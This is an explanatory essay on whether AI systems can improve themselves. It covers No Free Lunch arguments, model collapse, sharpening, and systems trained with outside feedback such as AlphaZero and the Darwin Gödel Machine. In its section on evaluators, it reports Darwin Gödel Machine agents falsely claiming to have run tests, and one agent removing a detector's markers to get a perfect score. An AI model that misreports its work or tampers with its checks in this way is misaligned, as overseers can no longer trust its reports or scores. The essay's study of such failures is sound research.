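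| Training | Strategy chosen as champion | Average worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 0.625 |
| One reply to each strategy | The one that paid more | 0.688 |
| One reply to each strategy | The one that paid less | 0.563 |
| Both replies to strategy 1 | Strategy 1 if it paid 1 both times, otherwise strategy 2 | 0.719 |

Choosing the strategy that paid less isn't better in any of the 16 games, because a single payoff of ½ proves that a strategy's worst case is ½, while a strategy that paid 1 could still have a worst case of 1. Testing one strategy thoroughly is also better on average than testing both superficially.

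The No Free Lunch theorem does not imply that all ways of training by self-play are equally good, but the better ones have only a tiny advantage in large games without structure. Suppose the opponent has 100 possible replies to each strategy and payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An untrained champion has an average worst-case payoff of about 0.0099, and testing all 100 replies to one strategy raises it only to about 0.0135. AlphaGo Zero's strength must therefore come mostly from the structure of Go, where lessons from one position carry over to similar ones.

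The result gives Dembski's critics little help because, according to Wolpert and Macready, typical coevolution in biology produces no champion, so the theorem still holds there. This supports Häggström's position over the one Wolpert took in his review of Dembski's book. Wolpert and Macready mention a possible exception, designing an organism that will probably survive a major change in its ecosystem, because the years after the change act as the outside opponent. Dembski, in *Fitness among competitive agents*, described the work on self-play as an attempt to get around "the force of No Free Lunch". Biologists don't need to get around the theorem, for the reasons Häggström gave.

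### Can a machine learn human behaviour from examples?

In the 2024 paper *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to prove that nobody can build human-like AI by training it on human data in any realistic amount of time. Their claim concerns learning from examples, not self-improvement. If it were correct, though, training on human data could not, in practice, produce a human-like system that might then improve itself.

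In "Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science," Iris van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect examples of situations, each paired with what a person did in it. She has to find a program, no longer than a fixed length, that behaves as a person might in new situations noticeably more often than a program choosing at random. Their "Ingenia Theorem" states that this task is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows so fast with the size of the situations that no real computer could finish it for large ones.

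To show how big the problem is, they estimate that a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations, a figure that S. E. Gyges singles out in the essay *Counting Arguments and AI*. The size of this number proves little by itself. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, but a program can easily learn from examples to separate the bright ones from the dark ones, because only the average shade matters.

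The actual proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already knew to be intractable, and not on the count. Someone receives strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does appreciably better than guessing. The problem is to decide which is true. According to the proof, if Dr. Ingenia had a successful learning method, she could run it on the labelled strings and see whether it did better than chance. That would solve an intractable problem, so she can't have such a method.

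*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this argument. In the informal part of the original paper, D is the distribution of situations and human responses, but in the proof, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns how people talk could fail on arbitrary labelled strings without being any worse at conversation.

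The paper's appendix requires the method to work "regardless of the distribution". The proof can succeed with that requirement, but it then shows only that some functions are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of its general type can be hard.

He also points out that the proof would work equally well with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in place of human behaviour. It would then show that no program can learn to classify those photographs, but neural networks have done so since 2012. They succeeded partly because their designers chose a convolutional structure, which suits natural images. Any real learning system has such an "inductive bias", a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others, and one of these biases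 might suit human behaviour.

One possible repair to the proof is to argue that human behaviour is almost arbitrary. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has put some weight on the condition that a computer can sample D efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this condition doesn't exclude distributions full of strings that no person would write. Another possible repair relies on people who follow complicated procedures with pen and paper. For example, someone might encrypt messages with a one-time pad, a secret random key used only once, and no learner could predict the result without the key. But other people couldn't predict it either, so a machine that failed at this would still be human-like.

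Van Rooij has sometimes stated the result more cautiously. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature, reported from one of her talks that learning a model of human cognition is intractable "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This version is much easier to defend, but engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a network's design. The cautious version also doesn't support the conclusion that any AI systems made in the short run are "at best decoys", which appears in a talk abstract published by the Society for Mathematical Psychology. Guerzhoy claims only that van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that machines can't learn human cognition from data.

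### Gyges's comparison with creationist arguments

Gyges calls all of these "counting arguments" and traces their form to creationist calculations about proteins, which resemble Dembski's estimate that at most one amino-acid chain in 10⁶⁰ folds. He compares such calculations to saying that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. The proteins that let us see red and green, for example, are about 96% identical, so one could evolve from the other fairly easily. Gyges puts misreadings of the No Free Lunch theorem in the same category. He says Van Rooij's argument would also rule out phone autocorrect, which works without checking every possible text.

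The comparison fits Chollet's inference from the theorem well, although Gyges doesn't discuss him. It fits van Rooij and colleagues less well, because their proof concerns a method that must work on every distribution, including the worst, and doesn't assume that anybody picks behaviours at random. They still make a related mistake, because they never show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

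The size of a search space sometimes measures how hard the search is, as when a thief tries combinations on a lock and gets no sign when she is close. To apply this to intelligence, a critic would need evidence, other than the size of the space, that learners in the real world also get no such feedback.

Gyges makes the same criticism of arguments, including Yudkowsky's, that AI will almost certainly cause a catastrophe. He thinks they infer the danger from the enormous number of possible minds that don't share human goals.

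## What self-training achieves with and without outside feedback

Several of the arguments against self-improving AI assume that the system gets no outside feedback. Researchers have tested this case by training models on text the models wrote themselves, which mostly makes them worse, though it can bring some early gains. They have also built systems that generate their own training material but have it checked externally, for example against the rules of a game or by running their code. This approach has produced large improvements.

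### Models trained on their own output

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment without outside feedback, published in *Nature* as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia articles, then had it write an artificial dataset of the same size by continuing snippets of those articles. They trained a fresh copy of the model on the artificial text, had it write the next dataset, and repeated this for several generations.

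They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The model trained on real articles had a perplexity of 34. Later generations, trained without any original articles, did worse by 20 to 28 points. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about architecture, the fifth generation wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

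Models trained on the output of earlier models can lose information with each generation, which Shumailov and colleagues call **model collapse**. Rare things tend to be lost first. Suppose a model mentions a particular bird in one sentence out of 1,000 on average, and writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the bird, and then the successor cannot learn about it. Even if every model perfectly matched the frequencies in its training data, sampling errors like this would eventually leave only one possible output.

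Geneticists call this process drift. If nothing favours any variant, chance eventually removes all but one from a population. But drift is slow in large populations. With M samples per generation, the probability that two randomly chosen outputs differ is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/M each generation. With 1,000 samples, that probability takes about 700 generations to halve.

Sampling error alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why models get worse within ten generations. Part of the reason is probably how they generate text. The *Nature* experiment used beam search, which favors likely continuations over unusual ones, so each generation exaggerates what was already common.

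In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied which parts of language disappear first. They ran ten generations of self-training with two models of about seven billion parameters each. Every generation restarted from the same pretrained model, so only the generated text was passed down, as when children learn a language from their parents' speech.

The rarest quarter of the tracked sentence constructions kept only 32% of its original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Rhetorical questions disappeared early, and plain transitive sentences survived. Irregular verbs became regular, and by the third generation "wringed" had replaced "wrung". Linguists have found that people also tend to make rare forms regular.

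Guo and colleagues also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, which is one sign that a language's parts combine systematically. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over the first three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. So self-training without feedback improved the score for a while. The rise also occurred when the starting text was already perfectly regular, so the model wasn't just removing irregularities from its data.

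They then tried discarding 30% of the text in each generation. Discarding it at random didn't help, and the final score was 0.33. In another version, a larger model graded each passage by whether a reader could answer questions about it, whether it contradicted itself and whether a summary could preserve its meaning. When they kept the best 70%, the score was 0.48 after ten generations. Keeping 70% is weak selection, which supplies at most about half a bit per generation by the −log₂ s ceiling. Irregular verbs still declined, by 15% instead of 43%. The graded version isn't strictly self-training, because the larger model's grades drew on its own training data.

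### Keeping the original data

In the *Nature* experiment without original data, each artificial dataset replaced the one before it. On the internet, new text is mostly added to the old. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two situations in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) by training small language models on simple children's stories. When synthetic stories replaced the originals, the models got steadily worse. When they accumulated alongside the originals, the error stayed the same or fell.

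They obtained similar results with models that generate the shapes of molecules. With a model that generates faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses still disappeared.

They also worked out why in a simple case, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each dataset replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error. If the data accumulate, the nth generation adds at most 1/n² as much error as the first, because the earlier data dilute the new errors. The total error is then at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the first generation's, which never exceeds 1.65. If each generation uses more synthetic data but discards the old data, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit.

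| Generations | Each dataset replaces the last | Replaced by ever larger synthetic datasets | All data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | at most 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | at most 1.64 |

Each figure is a generation's error divided by the first generation's error. None is below 1, so in this setup accumulation prevents collapse but doesn't make any later generation better than the first, which learned from real data alone.

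### Zenil's theorem and its condition

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, tried to prove that a fully autonomous AI must collapse. Let P be the distribution of real data and Qₜ the distribution of what the model writes at generation t. The next model trains on a mixture of the two:

P′ₜ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

Here αₜ is the share of the training signal that comes from outside the model. The theorem's condition is that αₜ shrinks towards zero. Zenil then derives two kinds of failure. If the outside share is exactly zero and each model closely fits a finite sample, variety decreases, as in the bird example. If the share only approaches zero, the model's average output μ drifts away from the real average μ_P:

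μₜ₊₁ = (1 − αₜ)μₜ + αₜμ_P + noise

The αₜμ_P term pulls the model back towards reality. With a constant 10% of outside data, the variance of the drift levels off at about 5.3 times the variance of one generation's noise. With no outside data, it reaches 100 times the variance of one generation's noise after 100 generations and keeps growing.

Zenil says the theorem doesn't apply if αₜ stays above some fixed positive level. The model then converges to the real distribution in the ideal case, where it can represent any distribution exactly. The theorem also doesn't apply to systems with fixed rules and an independent evaluator, even if they generate all their own data. Zenil counts feedback from an environment, simulator results and outputs approved by an external verifier as outside signal.

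This condition doesn't by itself determine whether models collapse. In the accumulation experiments, the original data make up half of the second model's training data, a third of the third's and 1/n of the nth's. Zenil cites this research as a case in which the outside share stays above a positive level, but the share approaches zero. The models trained on stories still didn't collapse. The results differ because his equation mixes real data only with the newest model's output and adds the same amount of noise each time. When every model also learns from all the earlier datasets, the added noise shrinks.

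Zenil argues that the theorem applies to the usual predictions of a technological singularity because they involve systems that need less and less input from people or their environment. That may be true of some predictions, but an AI system that runs experiments without human help still gets outside signal by Zenil's own definition. The theorem rules out endless improvement by a system that imitates itself, but few people who expect an intelligence explosion think it will happen that way.

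His proposed remedy is also doubtful. He suggests that a model could search for short programs that explain its data, and claims that this would escape the data-processing inequality because a preference for simple explanations is outside information. But that preference is the same whatever the world is like, so it has no mutual information with the world. Searching for simple programs might extract far more from the data, and could find a rule that a purely statistical learner would miss, but the information would still come from the data.

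### Sharpening

Some models improve by training on their own answers, with no outside feedback. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that this can't create information the model lacks. They call their explanation for the gains **sharpening**. A model may contain knowledge that its usual answers don't show, and self-training makes that knowledge easier to reach.

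This is possible because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A language model writes one word at a time, and finding its most probable complete answer can require an enormous search. But once it has an answer, the model can easily calculate that answer's probability.

Suppose a model starts its answer with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. After "A" it spreads its probability evenly over ten continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After "B" it gives one continuation 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. A program that always picks the most likely next word starts with "A" and produces a 6% answer. If the model instead samples ten answers and keeps the one to which it assigns the highest probability, it finds the 36% answer almost 99% of the time.

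Training the model on the answers it kept lets it give them straight away, without writing ten each time. Huang and colleagues analyse another version that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. If the score is the logarithm of the answer's original probability, the trained model follows

π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y)^(1 + 1/β)

where y is a complete answer, π_old and π_new are its probabilities before and after training, and β controls how closely the new model must stick to the old one. With β = 1, the probabilities are squared and rescaled to add up to 1, which raises the 36% answer to about 78%. A smaller β raises it further.

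Experiments on seven models and six tasks used the same method with 50 answers instead of ten. Selecting among the answers often gave better results than picking the likeliest next word at each step, and training on the selected answers also helped. In one of the models, correct answers to mathematics problems were noticeably more probable than incorrect ones, which sharpening requires.

But sharpening reinforces the answer a model already favors, whether or not it is correct. If the 36% answer is wrong, the model will now give it 78% of the time. A model also has to produce good answers often enough to find them. If a good answer comes up once in a million attempts, a sample of 50 will almost never include it. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that models asked to revise their own text usually stop improving within a few rounds, and that faulty reflection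 can reinforce a false belief.

Sharpening and model collapse both make likely outputs more likely and reduce variety. Losing unlikely outputs helps when they are mostly mistakes but does harm when they include rare facts. This may be why Guo and colleagues saw results improve before they declined.

### Four systems with outside feedback

The systems in this table generated most of their own training material or their own changes. Each also received feedback that didn't depend on its own judgment.

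| System | Outside feedback | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Who won each game | The rules, the learning method and the network's design |
| Absolute Zero | The results of running code | The Python language and the scoring formula |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scores on programming tests | The underlying language model, the tests and the selection procedure |
| AlphaProof | Whether the Lean program accepts a proof | The rules of logic and Lean's checking program |

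**AlphaZero**, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, started from random play. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who will win, and a search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations and choose a move. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its move estimates match the search's choices and its predictions of the winner match the actual result, which is determined by the rules of the game. Matching the search is a kind of sharpening, since the search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone.

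AlphaZero trained for nine hours by playing 44 million chess games against itself. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It did not train on human games, but its designers gave it the rules and a search method.

**Absolute Zero**, published in 2025, applies a similar idea to language models. The model invents small programming problems and then tries to solve them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer runs the code to check that the problem is valid and the answer correct.

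The model also earns a reward for inventing useful problems. If it solves a problem in two of eight attempts, the reward is 0.75, the fraction it failed. If it always succeeds or always fails, the reward is zero, so it earns the most from problems that are hard but possible. The researchers reported that a version with seven billion parameters improved by about 15 percentage points on mathematics tests, although it had practised only on code. Their description of the method as using "zero data" applies only to the last stage of training, because the model had already learned from a great deal of human writing and code.

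The **Darwin Gödel Machine** (2025) rewrites the software around a language model, such as the tools the model uses to edit files and the instructions for checking its work. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine was a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving the change beneficial. The 2025 system replaces the proof with tests on real programming tasks. It picks an agent from an archive, has it modify its own code, and scores the result. Any new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, and agents with higher scores are more likely to be picked.

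Over 80 rounds, the best score on one set of tasks rose from 20% to 50%. Improvement was slower when a fixed agent made all the changes, so the agents' gains in programming seem to have made them better at improving agents. This is a real but limited example of recursive self-improvement. The underlying language model never changed, which presumably limits how far such a system can go.

**AlphaProof**, also from DeepMind, learned to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Its developers used a language model to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into roughly 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and learned from its successes. Many translations were inaccurate, but Lean could still check proofs of the mistranslated statements. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof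 solved three of the five non-geometry problems after people translated them into Lean.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it hadn't made public. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the results without them could contain errors. Lean can verify a proof even if Lean wasn't used to train the model that wrote it, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

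### Did these systems learn anything new?

One could argue that even training with correct outside feedback only sharpens what a model can already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares language models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The trained models do better with only a few attempts, but the original models solve more problems with many attempts. The original models could already produce the trained models' reasoning, and the trained models' range often narrowed as training went on. Learning from a stronger "teacher" model did add new kinds of reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning can also add new reasoning abilities when problems are ordered by difficulty.

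This is useful evidence about particular training methods, but "already in the model" is a vague standard. A program that plays random legal chess moves can produce any game, including one of world-champion quality. If there are 30 legal moves in each position, it plays a given sequence of 40 good moves about once in 10⁵⁹ attempts. AlphaZero began as roughly this kind of player and learned from the results of games which moves win, so its training did more than make existing knowledge easier to reach.

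In Dembski and Marks's terms, self-training adds active information with or without outside feedback, because either way it makes success more probable. In sharpening, the preference for successful answers comes from the model's own confidence, so training can't correct answers that are confidently wrong. Outside feedback, such as a game result or a failed program, can correct those errors.

### Evaluators that a system can fool

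Zenil objects that AlphaZero depends on a perfect judge, and that none exists for conversation or for most reasoning about the physical world. He expects that a judge that is a trained model would collapse as well, and that the system would exploit one that is a simple fixed rule.

A system can still learn from an imperfect judge. Suppose half of the system's answers are correct and the judge gives the right verdict 75% of the time, with mistakes at random. Each verdict then provides about 0.19 bits of information on whether the answer was correct, so the system needs several times as many verdicts as it would from a perfect judge.

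Systematic errors are a bigger problem because a system can learn to produce them on purpose. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes claimed to have run tests they hadn't run, so the developers added a detector and asked the system to reduce these false claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on. The score depended on a file the agent could edit, so it wasn't really outside feedback.

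Correct feedback can also leave blind spots. In 2022, researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that learned from self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. The new program was otherwise a weak player, but it won most of its games against KataGo by steering it into unusual positions that KataGo misjudged. KataGo's training games had all been scored correctly by the rules of Go, but they had seldom included such positions.

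### What feedback costs

A computer can score a chess game with very little computation, but AlphaZero still needed some 5,000 specialised chips to play its 44 million games. A full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, mostly for running language models on the tests. Feedback is harder still to get in biology, where a drug trial can take years and faster computers don't shorten the time patients take to recover.

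Human knowledge is also feedback that takes effort to produce. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes model collapse as two problems familiar from research on cultural evolution. Copies lose detail, and they go out of date when the world changes. Better copying would help only with lost detail, because even a perfect copy goes out of date. The paper asks who will produce fresh data, and whether AI systems built on people's work will leave them any reason to continue.

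Even in AI research, which seems well suited to automation, new training methods need testing on real models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If an AI system thinks of ten times as many ideas but the laboratory can test only as many as before, most of the extra ideas will remain untested.

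Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to speed up some parts of the work more than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing time. If AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient but can't improve the other, the total computing time falls by only about half. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as in making existing programs run faster. Better model designs are harder to check, and progress on them may be slower.

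### How fast AI research is speeding up

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company measured this itself, using its own models as raters. It also reported no sustained doubling in the speed of progress.

These findings are compatible. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would go only 1.35 times as fast. Leading a piece of work also doesn't mean finishing it sooner, particularly if people have to check the result or wait for an experiment.

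Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without growth in computing power or the number of researchers. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Their calculation works as follows:

1. Suppose a model that is one point better raises research effort by a fraction x.
2. On past evidence, algorithms then become more efficient by about the same fraction.
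3. Each increase in efficiency by a fraction x raises the index by about 6.5x points.
4. The original point therefore leads to another full point if 6.5x is at least 1, which makes x about 0.15.

So each point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%.

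At 9% per point, each point leads to about 0.56 of another, which leads to 0.32 of another, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. AI would then be speeding up its own development considerably, but progress would still depend on more computing power and other outside inputs. To reach 15% per point over the same period, staff would have had to become about nine times as productive.

The fourfold figure is a self-assessment that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. If so, the feedback is even weaker. But they also think the feedback is getting stronger, because recent models help researchers much more than early ones did, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

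The threshold is uncertain too. Step 2 relies on estimates that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have been tripling every year, and the efficiency estimate dates from 2024. OpenAI has since said that the share of its research computing spent on internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, each unit of effort achieves less than the calculation assumes, and the threshold is above 15%.
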